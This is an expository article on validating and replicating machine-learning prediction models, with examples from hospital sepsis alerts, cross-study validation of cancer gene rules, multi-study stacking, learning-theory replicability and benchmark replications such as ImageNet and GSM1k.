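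Ghimire and colleagues call external validation a prerequisite for using these models. Ben Van Calster and others go further in the 2023 article *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that performance will vary because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. The tuberculosis clinics are an example of differing patients, and the retinal photographs are an example of differing measurements. Since validation never finishes, a hospital can't wait for it to end before using a rule. The sensible reading is that a validation result should be reported with its place and date, and that a hospital should keep checking a rule after it starts using it.

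### When disagreement is a finding and when it is an error

The National Academies say that non-replication can help science when it comes from complexity or variation in the thing under study that researchers don't yet understand, because tracking down the source adds knowledge. They say it only wastes effort when it comes from publication bias, misaligned incentives, inappropriate statistics, poor design, errors or incomplete reporting.

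If a sepsis rule's AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.75 at a new hospital because patients there have other diseases that mimic sepsis, the fall is a finding, and the developer can warn similar hospitals. If it falls because the developer's test set contained patients from the training set, the 0.85 was inflated and the lower figure only corrects it. Many real drops have both kinds of cause, as those of the schizophrenia rules probably did.

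It makes sense to look for errors first. They are usually easier to find, and there is little point in comparing two populations to explain a drop in performance if the published figure was wrong.

### Rerun the computation, then look for leakage

An assessor who reran the original computation before the test, to check the copy of the rule, can skip this step. Otherwise, the drop in performance may come from the software. *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care* (Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi, 2020) points out that software libraries set many values silently and that these defaults can change between versions, so two people running the same code may get substantially different results. If the developer retrained the model, the random seed matters too. Beam and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the seed could inflate estimated performance as much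 as twofold.

Code that runs without errors can still contain leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, each reporting leakage in its own field's literature, with 294 papers affected. They consider 294 a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count also doesn't show how common leakage is, because the papers weren't a random sample.

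They sort leakage into eight types. The examples here are invented ones for a sepsis rule.

| Type of leakage | Example |
| --- | --- |
| No test set | The developer reports the AUC for the training patients |
| Preparing training and test data together | Missing lactate results get an average that includes test patients |
| Choosing features on all the data | The developer picks the blood tests that best predict sepsis in everyone, test patients included |
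| Duplicates | The same hospital visit is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | The rule uses an antibiotic order that doctors place once they suspect sepsis |
| Testing on the past | The rule trains on 2022 and "predicts" 2020 |
| Dependent cases | One patient's visits are split between the two sets |
| Biased test sample | The test leaves out borderline cases |

Even a modest leak of training cases into the test set can inflate a rule's measured accuracy. Suppose a rule is right for 70% of new patients, and 20% of its test cases are duplicates of training cases that it gets right every time. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. In a new hospital, its accuracy will seem to drop 6 points even though the patients are no different.

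Testing a rule on new patients from the original hospital can help show why its performance fell elsewhere. An inflated figure should fall everywhere, including at the original hospital, whereas a drop caused by a difference between populations should appear only where the population differs. Overfitting and leakage give the same result on this check, so the assessor still has to read the code to tell them apart. The check can also miss an illegitimate feature. If doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, a rule that uses those orders will score well in every hospital and be of little use in any of them.

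Kapoor and Narayanan's terms differ from those used here in two ways. They call leakage a reproducibility failure, because they count a finding as reproducible only if the researchers also analysed the data correctly. Under the National Academies' definition, leaky code is reproducible, because it returns the same inflated number every time. They also count a biased test sample as leakage, as in the case of a pneumonia model that failed on X-rays from a second hospital. It is clearer to call that leakage only if the developer claimed that the model would work in other hospitals. A developer who claimed success only in the hospital where the model was tested made no error, and the failure elsewhere is a finding about where the model works.

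### Compare the labels and the measurements

The next question is whether the two studies recorded the same things. Differences in recording can explain a lot. In the retinal test, blurred photographs accounted for most of an apparent doubling of disease. This discovery changed what the assessor had to explain, but it didn't show whether the algorithms worked well.

The best way to check labels is to score the same predictions against more than one reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) compared each system with both laboratory results and radiologists' readings, using X-rays of migrants from several countries. A system whose results match the radiologists' readings but not the laboratory results has probably learned to read X-rays as radiologists do, including their mistakes.

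When a study compares only two sites, they usually differ in several ways at once. The tuberculosis clinics used different makes of X-ray machine and saw different patients. In the retinal test, about half of the Atlanta patients were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle, and pigmentation can affect the photographs. Comparing two averages cannot separate the effect of pigmentation from the effect of dilation.

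An experiment can test whether a difference between studies explains a failed replication. The National Academies describe a psychology case in which 17 laboratories failed to replicate a study of facial expressions and mood. Other researchers noticed that all 17 had filmed their participants, which the original study hadn't. They randomly assigned people to be filmed or not, and the effect appeared without the camera (p = 0.01) but not with it (p = 0.85). Random assignment was the right design, although comparing two p-values is a crude way to test whether filming changed the effect. Researchers in Seattle could dilate the pupils of a random half of their patients and measure how much of the gap closed.

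### Split the drop between case mix and changed risks

If errors and recording differences don't explain why a rule does worse at a new hospital, the remaining explanation is the patients. Either the hospital has more of the kinds of patients for whom the rule always predicted poorly, or patients with the same features have different risks than they did in the original data.

Direct standardisation can separate these. Epidemiologists have long used it to compare death rates between populations of different ages. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of patients with features x in the old and new hospitals, and let e₀(x) and e₁(x) be the rule's error rates for those patients in each. The rise in the overall error rate is then

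Σ q(x) e₁(x) − Σ p(x) e₀(x) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e₀(x) + Σ q(x) [e₁(x) − e₀(x)]

The first sum on the right is the effect of case mix, and the second is the effect of changed risks. In an invented example, a rule raises an alert only for a high fever.

| | Old hospital: patients | Old hospital: error rate | New hospital: patients | New hospital: error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fever, no alert | 700 | 4% | 500 | 4% |
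| Mild fever, no alert | 200 | 25% | 300 | 30% |
| High fever, alert | 100 | 30% | 200 | 50% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 10.8% | 1,000 | 21.0% |

The error rate rises by 10.2 points. At the old error rates, the rule would have made 20 + 75 + 60 = 155 errors on the new hospital's patients, or 15.5%. So the case mix accounts for 4.7 points of the rise, and changed risks account for the other 5.5.

The split between the two causes depends on the order of calculation. Applying the new error rates to the old patients gives 28 + 60 + 50 = 138 errors, or 13.8%. In this order, changed risks account for only 3.0 points and the case mix for 7.2. Both calculations are correct. They differ because high fevers became both more common and harder to interpret, and the order determines which cause the overlap is counted under. An assessor should report both versions, or at least say which one they used.

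With dozens of features, most combinations of values will have too few patients for a table. The assessor can instead weight each patient from the old hospital by q(x)/p(x), which here would count each one with a high fever twice. A membership model like the one Debray and colleagues use can estimate these weights, provided it leaves out the outcome. The method fails if the new hospital has kinds of patients that were absent from the old one, because there is no old error rate to weight, so the assessor needs to report errors for those patients separately.

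As with COVID-19 and a rule that uses only fever, the calculation will count a change in an unrecorded feature as changed risks.

### Look at subgroups last

Subgroup results can show where a problem lies, as CAD4TB's result in children does. But a disappointed developer may also search subgroups for an excuse, and some differences between subgroups arise by chance. The National Academies describe a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, for which the journal requested extra subgroup analyses. The statistician Richard Peto agreed on condition that he could add one by star sign, and it appeared to show that aspirin didn't help Geminis or Libras.

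If an assessor picks out a subgroup after seeing the rule's performance drop, that subgroup is only a possible explanation until the rule also fails for the same kind of patient in another hospital.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, around the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They applied one threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

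| Days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the share of patients with an alert grew 2.19-fold. The number of alerts grew 1.43-fold while the number of patients fell by a factor of 1.53, and 1.43 × 1.53 = 2.19. By this calculation, the fall in the number of patients accounts for more than half of the increase.

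The drop in patients also came before most of the rise in alerts. In the first two weeks, the hospitals lost 30% of their patients, while alerts rose by only 13%. Hospitals were cancelling planned operations, and patients having planned operations, such as knee replacements, seldom set off sepsis alerts. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients hardly changed while alerts rose by 44%, and this later rise is the part that needs an explanation involving COVID-19.

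The number of extra alerts depends on how many the 3,525 missing patients would have caused. The hospitals had 410 more alerts a day than expected if those patients would have caused none, and about 740 more if they would have caused alerts at the average rate.

Leakage can't explain the rise in alerts, because leakage inflates measured accuracy, and Wong, Cao and colleagues state that they did not evaluate accuracy. The lack of an accuracy measurement is also the main gap in the evidence. Parmigiani describes the rise as a deterioration in the model's performance, but a good model should also have raised more alerts if more of the patients had sepsis.

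Many patients with COVID-19 may have had sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis caused by the coronavirus in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. A model that flagged exactly those patients would be right every time if the outcome were sepsis of any kind, but nearly always wrong if it were bacterial sepsis, which many hospitals' sepsis procedures were built to treat.

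Assessors therefore have to settle the label before they judge the model. An assessor with the patient records could score the alerts against both definitions, before and during the pandemic, and then standardise for age, fever and type of admission. Whatever the result, the disagreement looks like the helpful kind, since the hospitals had different patients in April than in February. Michigan's decision to pause the alerts didn't depend on the result, because its nurses had more alerts than they could use, and accurate ones would have taken just as long to check.

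## Testing a training procedure across datasets

A hospital whose alerts have become unreliable can retrain the model behind them on its own recent patients instead of switching it off. Retraining produces a new prediction rule, so tests of the old rule don't apply to it. But the hospital can still ask whether the training procedure produced good rules when other hospitals ran it on their own records.

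Parmigiani's definitions apply to a fixed rule, but he writes that people should also ask about the replicability of the procedures that produce rules. Chance affects the result of testing a procedure twice, because a different sample of training patients would have produced a different rule, and a different sample of test patients would have given the same rule a different score. Bernau (2014), in *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data*, therefore separates the error rate of one finished rule from a procedure's average error rate over all the training samples it might have received. The first matters to a physician who uses the rule, and the second matters more to someone choosing a procedure.

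The procedure includes every step that the data can influence. If a developer tries 400 settings and keeps the best, the search is part of the procedure, and an assessor has to repeat the whole search each time, using only the training patients. Within one dataset, assessors usually do this with nested cross-validation, using an inner round to choose the settings and an outer round to test the result on patients whose data did not influence the choice.

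### Train on one study, test on the others

Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, trained each procedure on one study at a time and tested the resulting rule on every other study. The results for each procedure form a square table, the cross-study validation matrix, with a row for each training study and a column for each test study. The diagonal entries, where the training and test studies are the same, come from ordinary cross-validation within that study.

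Here is an invented matrix of AUCs for a procedure that three hospitals use to build sepsis rules.

| | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained at A | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Trained at B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Trained at C | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The diagonal entries average 0.81 and the other six average 0.63. If a consultant promises that any hospital can train a good model on its own records, the relevant entries are those on the diagonal, where the procedure does well. The other six are relevant when a vendor trains a model in one hospital and sells it to others.

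Each row shows how one fixed rule performs in several hospitals, so the assessor can apply the earlier tests of agreement to it. Each column shows how several rules perform on the same patients. Hospital C's rule fails at the other hospitals and their rules fail at C, probably because features and outcomes are related differently at C. The diagonal doesn't show this, because C's rule predicts outcomes for C's patients about as well as the other hospitals' rules do for their own patients.

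If only C's row were poor, C might instead have too few patients to train a good rule. If C's column were poor, including the diagonal entry, but C's rule did well elsewhere, that would suggest badly recorded outcomes at C, or patients whose outcomes are hard for any rule to predict.

### A gap of 0.06 in breast cancer

Bernau and colleagues applied the method to eight breast cancer datasets, each with 57 to 507 suitable patients. Six procedures used the activity of thousands of genes to predict how long patients would live without the cancer spreading. Cross-validation gave higher scores than cross-study validation for all six. The difference was about 0.06 on the C-index, according to the manuscript in Bernau's dissertation.

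That is a large difference on this scale. Suppose half of a population is at high risk and half at low risk, and a rule assigns everyone to the correct half. If the high-risk half has 2.7 times the event rate of the low-risk half, the rule's C-index is only about 0.62. For the C-index to reach 0.68, the ratio would have to double to 5.4.

The team also ran simulations to find out where the gap came from. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew eight studies at random from the real ones, sampled 150 patients for each, and generated survival times from a model fitted to real data. Cross-validated scores averaged around 0.65 and cross-study scores around 0.55. Rules tested on a second, independent sample from the same study as the training patients scored slightly higher than in cross-validation. So cross-validation estimated performance on new patients from the same study accurately, if slightly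 too low, and overestimated it only for other studies.

This differs from overfitting, where a rule also does worse on new patients from the original hospital. In the simulations, the procedures picked up relationships that really held in one study but not in the next. The median correlation between the rules' risk scores and the true ones was 0.6 in the study used for training and 0.2 across studies.

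A good cross-validated score is also weak evidence that a study's rule will predict well in other studies. For ridge regression, one of the better procedures, the correlation between a study's cross-validated score and its rule's average score in the other studies was about 0.2. That comparison included only six studies, so the true correlation could be considerably stronger or weaker.

The comparison used six of the eight studies because the other two were outliers. Their C-indices were close to 0.5 whether the team used them for training or for testing. They were also the smallest studies, with 57 and 75 suitable patients. A small training sample can produce a poor rule, but a small test sample only makes the score noisy, so size alone doesn't explain why rules trained on other studies also failed on these two. The manuscript suggests larger tumours and more patients whose cancer had reached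 the lymph nodes as other possible reasons.

Bernau recommends summarising the matrix by the median of its off-diagonal entries, because outliers affect it less than they affect the mean. This protection is limited, since each outlying study affects both a row and a column. In the invented matrix, four of the six off-diagonal entries involve Hospital C, and the median is 0.575, lower than the mean. With two outliers among eight studies, 26 of the 56 off-diagonal entries involve at least one of them. If those 26 are all lower than the other 30, the median is close to the lowest of the 30.

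An assessor should therefore report the whole matrix. Anyone who drops an outlying study should show the results with and without it, since the decision comes after seeing the scores. *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods* (Trippa, Waldron and colleagues, 2015) treats the differences between studies and the comparison of procedures as a single statistical problem. This avoids discarding studies by eye and then analysing the rest without accounting for that selection. The matrix entries are also not independent. The 56 off-diagonal scores in the breast cancer matrix come from only eight datasets, so resampling should draw whole studies, as in the cluster bootstrap.

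### Leaving out one study at a time

A developer with records from eight hospitals would rarely train on just one, so leave-one-study-out testing is closer to what the developer would do. The assessor trains on all the studies except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each study, which gives eight scores for eight studies.

Ordinary cross-validation on the combined records is a similar but easier test. It divides patients at random, so a rule tested on patients from Hospital A has already been trained on other patients from Hospital A. The rule can pick up patterns specific to A, such as how its doctors order blood tests, and these raise its score. When the assessor leaves out all of A's patients, the rule is tested without that advantage, as it would be in a new hospital.

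*Cross-cohort gut microbiome associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma* (2022) used both designs on gut bacteria data. The researchers trained classifiers on single groups of patients and tested them on each of the others, then pooled all but one group for training and tested on the group left out. In the first design, each prediction was the median from 500 models, produced by repeating five-fold cross-validation 100 times on the training group. Taking the median reduces the disagreement caused by how the patients were divided into folds, so more of the remaining disagreement reflects differences between the groups.

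Training on more data doesn't always improve a rule's performance on a new dataset. In the schizophrenia trials, rules trained on four trials did no better on the fifth than rules trained on a single trial.

In leave-one-study-out validation, the rules share most of their training data. With eight studies, any two rules have six training studies in common, so their scores may agree partly because the rules are nearly the same. An outlying study is also harder to spot than in the full matrix, because it contributes to the training of every rule except the one tested on it. However, each rule in the full matrix is trained on less data than a developer would use.

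### Training for other hospitals

A developer who has several studies can also use the differences between them during training. In 2018 Prasad Patil and Parmigiani proposed multi-study stacking, which combines rules from separate studies and gives more weight to those that predict well in the others. Ramchandran, Patil and Parmigiani (2020), in *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners*, set out the steps:

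1. Train one rule on each of the K studies.
2. Use every rule to predict the outcome of every patient in all the studies. This gives K predictions per patient.
3. Run a regression of the true outcomes on these K predictions, with no negative weights allowed. Ramchandran and colleagues add a ridge penalty, which shrinks large weights without forcing any of them to zero.
4. For a new patient, multiply each rule's prediction by its weight and add up the results.

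Suppose the regression gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the rules from Hospitals A, B and C, with no constant term. If these rules predict risks of 20%, 30% and 70% for a new patient, the combined prediction is 0.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 29%. A plain average would be 40%, because it gives the rule from C the same weight as the others.

The second step includes each rule's predictions for its own training patients, which can look much too accurate. With ten studies of equal size, these are a tenth of the predictions that determine a rule's weight, but with two studies they are half. Replacing them with cross-validated predictions corrects this. The regression also treats every patient equally, so larger studies have more influence on the weights. Among the 15 ovarian cancer datasets that Ramchandran and colleagues used, the largest had 510 patients and the smallest 42, so the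 largest had about 12 times as much influence. The regression also doesn't require equal performance across hospitals, so stacking can raise average performance while still leaving large differences between hospitals.

The alternative is to merge all the records and train one rule on them. According to Ramchandran and colleagues, the combined rules did better than merging in Patil and Parmigiani's simulations when the relationship between features and outcomes varied across studies. When it didn't vary, merging did better for every type of model except random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

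The 2020 paper examined this exception by combining real gene measurements from the ovarian cancer datasets with simulated outcomes, training on ten datasets and testing on the other five. Stacked forests predicted better than a single forest trained on the merged data, and weighting the individual trees improved predictions further. But a plain average of the separate forests did worse than merging, which suggests the benefit came from the weighting and not from training separately. The merged forest gave all its trees equal weight, so the comparison doesn't show whether a merged forest with weighted trees would have done just as well.

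Stacking also beat merging when the researchers split one study of 510 patients into five parts and gave every part the same relationship between genes and outcome. Some of its advantage with forests therefore does not come from differences between hospitals. In the main simulations, every method got worse as the relationships diverged further, until all of them performed almost equally.

### When merging does better

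*Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning* (Guan, Parmigiani and Patil, 2019) studies the same choice mathematically. Parmigiani (2022) uses "transition point" for the amount of heterogeneity at which combining separate rules becomes better than merging.

A small example shows why there is such a point. Two hospitals, with 900 and 100 patients, each estimate how strongly one feature affects an outcome. The feature and the unexplained part of the outcome both have a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate from n patients has a sampling variance of about 1/n. The true effect also varies between hospitals, with standard deviation τ. Merging weights the hospitals by size, 0.9 to 0.1, while a plain average weights them equally. As estimates of the average effect across hospitals, their expected squared errors are

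merging: 0.82τ² + 0.0010

averaging: 0.50τ² + 0.0028

The 0.82 is 0.9² + 0.1², and the 0.50 is 0.5² + 0.5².

| τ | Merging | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |
| 0.075 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.023 |

If the effect is the same everywhere, each patient is equally informative and the larger hospital should get more weight. If the effect varies, the extra patients at the larger hospital mostly make the estimate of that hospital's own effect more precise, which is less useful for predicting the effect at a third hospital. The two methods perform equally well at τ ≈ 0.075. They would give the same answer here at any value of τ if the hospitals were of equal size, so the choice between them depends on the hospitals' sizes as well as on how much their effects differ.

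Some differences between studies come from measurement, and a developer may be able to remove those before training. *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* (2023) argues for adjusting the studies' measurements to make them comparable and then merging the data. It compares this approach with seven ways of combining separate rules, including a plain average, weights based on sample size and stacking. Adjustment can correct for a laboratory machine that reads 10% too high, but not for a feature that predicts the outcome in one hospital and not in another.

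Privacy may prevent hospitals from pooling their records, but they can still train separate models and share only those. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, describe this as a simple form of federated learning. A plain average of the models requires no shared records. Stacking requires a little more cooperation, because each hospital has to run the others' models on its own patients.

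A developer can choose between merging and stacking by trying both in a leave-one-study-out test. The better score will be slightly too high, for the same reason that the best score among 400 settings is too high, so an unbiased final estimate requires another study that was not used to make the choice.

### The same rule from a new sample

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a strict definition of replicability used in theoretical computer science. Under this definition, a training procedure is replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, it returns exactly the same rule when it runs again with the same random numbers on a new sample from the same population.

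The researchers used "reproducibility" in the title, but wrote in a footnote that they hadn't known of the ACM's revised terms and would use "replicability" from then on. "Replicability" also fits the National Academies' definitions, since the second run uses new data.

An ordinary procedure can fail the test even when both runs use the same random numbers. Standard logistic regression uses no random numbers, but two samples of patients will give slightly different coefficients and therefore different rules. Impagliazzo and colleagues address this by rounding the result to a randomly positioned grid.

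Suppose two teams each estimate the share of sepsis patients who have a fever. The true share is 0.60, and their estimates are 0.595 and 0.608. Each team then rounds its estimate to the midpoint of the interval it falls in, using fixed boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on. The first team reports 0.5 and the second reports 0.7. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because however close the estimates come to 0.60, they will fall on opposite sides of that boundary about half the time.

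The teams can instead keep the cell width of 0.2 but shift the whole grid by a random amount, which they draw once and share. With a shift of 0.07, the boundaries near their estimates are at 0.47 and 0.67, and both teams report 0.57. They disagree only if a boundary falls between the two estimates. Since both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, they are at most 0.02 apart, so the probability of this is at most

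0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1

If each team drew its own shift, the midpoints themselves would differ and the reports would almost never match.

Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, prove that, apart from trivial cases, a procedure must be randomised to meet the definition. They also study a version in which the two runs don't share random numbers. For many learning tasks, the probability of getting the same rule in this version cannot exceed some limit below 1. When the runs do share random numbers, a procedure that meets the definition can be modified to bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

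### What identical output costs

The grid makes the answer less accurate. Rounding to a midpoint can move an estimate by up to 0.1, so a report may be 0.11 from the truth even though the estimate was within 0.01. For a share near one half, getting within 0.01 in 95% of samples takes about 9,600 patients, while about 80 would be enough to get within 0.11 without the grid. Narrower cells reduce the rounding error but make disagreement more likely. With cells 0.04 wide, the rounding error is at most 0.02, but the limit on the probability of disagreement rises to one half.

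Lowering the limit ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 with the same cells also takes 100 times as many patients, because both estimates must then be within 0.001 of the truth. The number of patients grows as 1/ρ², which Impagliazzo and colleagues prove is close to the best any method can achieve for estimates of this kind.

A whole prediction rule needs more data still. Impagliazzo and colleagues give a procedure for learning a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and flags a case if the total passes a threshold. Leaving aside slowly growing factors, the number of cases that guarantees success grows in proportion to

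d^(10/9) / (m^(76/9) ρ^(20/9) e^(28/9))

where d is the number of features, e is the permitted error rate and m is the margin, the width of the gap between the two classes. Doubling the number of features multiplies the requirement by about 2.2, and cutting ρ to a tenth of its value multiplies it by about 167. Halving the margin multiplies it by nearly 350. The guarantee also assumes that a gap exists, whereas patients with and without sepsis usually overlap. A version that runs in reasonable time needs even more cases.

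For some simple tasks, no amount of data is enough to meet the strict definition. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) starts from the result that no procedure can meet it when learning a cut-off on a continuous scale for every possible population. However fine a grid is chosen in advance, the patients might all lie within a stretch of the scale too narrow for it to divide. The paper's looser version requires only that the two rules almost always agree about any given patient. For a fixed level of agreement, this takes about as much data as ordinary learning does.

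A replicable procedure needs more data, but it also guards against overfitting. If it would have produced the same rule from other patients, it can't have fitted the quirks of its training patients, so the rule's accuracy in training is close to its accuracy on new patients from the same population. For the same reason, the rule seldom depends on any one person's record. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that this gives a kind of privacy that outsiders can test efficiently, whereas differential privacy, the standard guarantee, is very hard to test efficiently.

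### Same rule or same performance

Cross-study validation tests whether a procedure's rules perform similarly in different populations, while the learning-theory definition requires the procedure to produce the same rule from different samples of the same population. A procedure can have either property without the other.

A procedure that ignores its training data and always returns the rule "flag every patient with a fever" meets the strict definition perfectly, with ρ = 0. Yet in the earlier example of concept shift, that rule had an AUC of 0.75 in one hospital and 0.63 in another. A more sensible procedure could behave the same way, because the definition does not cover what happens when the population changes. If two hospitals retrain the model and the relationship between fever and the outcome differs between them, they should get different rules.

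For the opposite case, suppose that in every hospital, each of two blood tests is positive for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. The procedure bases its rule on whichever test did better in the training sample. Each test is equally likely to be chosen, so two samples from the same hospital lead to different rules about half the time. Yet either rule has an AUC of 0.85 in every hospital, so every off-diagonal entry in the cross-study matrix would be 0.85 apart from sampling error.

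The choice of rule still matters to individual patients. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, then among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, they disagree about 32 patients with sepsis and 162 without it. Nearly a fifth of the patients would get a different answer depending on which records happened to be in the training sample, and averages over a hospital would not show these disagreements.

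The learning-theory guarantee is proved for every population the theorem allows, and it doesn't require data from several hospitals. A cross-study matrix is evidence only about the studies in it and others like them, but unlike the guarantee, it compares different populations.

An assessor can check both kinds of consistency without requiring identical rules. To measure stability within a hospital, they can randomly split its records in half, train on each half with the same random seed, and count how many patients in a third group get different alerts from the two rules. The cross-study matrix shows how well such rules perform elsewhere. The first check is especially useful for a hospital that retrains its model every year, because some patients' alerts may change after each update even if the AUC stays the same.

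## Judging claims that one model outperforms another

A hospital that plans to retrain or replace its sepsis model has to choose among several candidates. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark. If model A gets 85% of the items right and model B gets 82%, they report that A outperforms B.

The 2019 definitions also apply to comparisons between models. Rerunning both models on the public items with the published code tests reproducibility. Testing both on new items, written by the same process as the old ones, is a replication. Testing them on another task or population, such as exam questions in Thai instead of English, tests generalizability.

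Rerunning a language model falls between recomputing a result and replicating it, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) scored advice from 18 models. Anyone can recompute its main tables exactly from the stored data, but asking the models again produces different answers. Each model answered each scenario once, so nobody knows how much the overall rates would change on a second run. Asking the same questions again produces new data, as a replication does, but it tests only whether the results depend on randomness in the answers, not whether they depend on the choice of questions.

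### Score levels and rankings

A model can rank first on two benchmarks but score higher on one than on the other. The table shows invented scores for three models on an original benchmark and three new versions of it.

| | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 72% | 75% |
| Model B | 75% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Model C | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

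On version 1, every score is 10 points lower than on the original, but the order and the gaps are the same. Version 2 also keeps the order, but the spread shrinks from 20 points to 2, a gap that chance could easily reverse. On version 3, the average score matches the original, but A and B swap places. The claim that A gets 80% right therefore fails on all three versions, while the claim that A is better than B fails only on version 3. For this reason, *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build cheaper versions of existing benchmarks, measures whether rankings agree separately from the scale and spread of the scores.

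### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known replication of a benchmark reproduced the models' ranking but not their accuracy scores. ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original process as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, had online workers check them under the original instructions, and selected 10,000. They tested models from about a decade of research.

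Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and moved from first place to third. AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 80% on the old images would be expected to score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would be expected to score about 57%, so the 10-point lead would grow slightly.

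This was surprising, because researchers had been reusing the same test images for years and keeping whatever designs did well on them. If their progress had come from fitting those images, the later models should have lost much of their lead on new ones. Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out a milder effect, in which reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Each worker had looked at a grid of photographs and picked out those showing a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. They made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different selection rules.

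| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet the rule used to select them changed accuracy by 14 points. The main result, a drop of 11 to 14 points, comes from the first set. Its images should have been about as easy as the originals, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

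Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new images were not as easy as the originals. With only about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequencies were noisy, which biased the matching. Suppose that workers pick clear images 90% of the time and unclear ones 50% of the time, and that clear images make up 80% of the original benchmark but only 20% of the new candidates. Among images that 8 out of 10 workers picked, about 95% of the originals are clear, but only about 52% of the candidates, because the candidates include many more unclear images that could reach 8 by chance. The two groups look equally easy, but new workers would pick the originals about 88% of the time on average and the candidates about 71%.

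Engstrom and colleagues showed each of the real images to 40 new workers. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. They estimate that this difference explains 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) unexplained. The estimate depends on a statistical model of the workers' errors, and two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. By all three estimates, more than half the drop came from how the replication chose its images. Anyone who matches new test items to old ones on a noisy measure of difficulty should measure difficulty again, with different people, after choosing the items.

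### Fresh questions for language models

Language models learn from huge collections of text that may include the test questions and their answers, which is a form of leakage. Testing the models on new questions can reveal it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with scores on GSM1k, a newly written set. Xwin-Math-7B scored 52.9% on GSM8K and 42.8% on GSM1k, while CodeLlama-70b-Instruct scored 49.7% and 47.1%, so their ranking reversed.

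GSM1k was built to match GSM8K on how often humans solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a lower score on GSM1k could still mean either that models had memorised GSM8K's problems or that the new problems were harder in some way that had not been matched. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops in score, which favours memorisation.

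Later researchers tried to separate the two explanations with control benchmarks. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each existing problem into a template, a generator of suitable values and a program that computes the answer. A problem about Alice giving 2 of her 5 apples to Bob becomes a family of problems with other names and numbers. This is narrower than a full replication because the variants introduce no new kinds of problem. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on both the originals and the variants. The originals included problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

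| Benchmark | Original problems | New variants | Change in points | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 0.71 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 0.87 |
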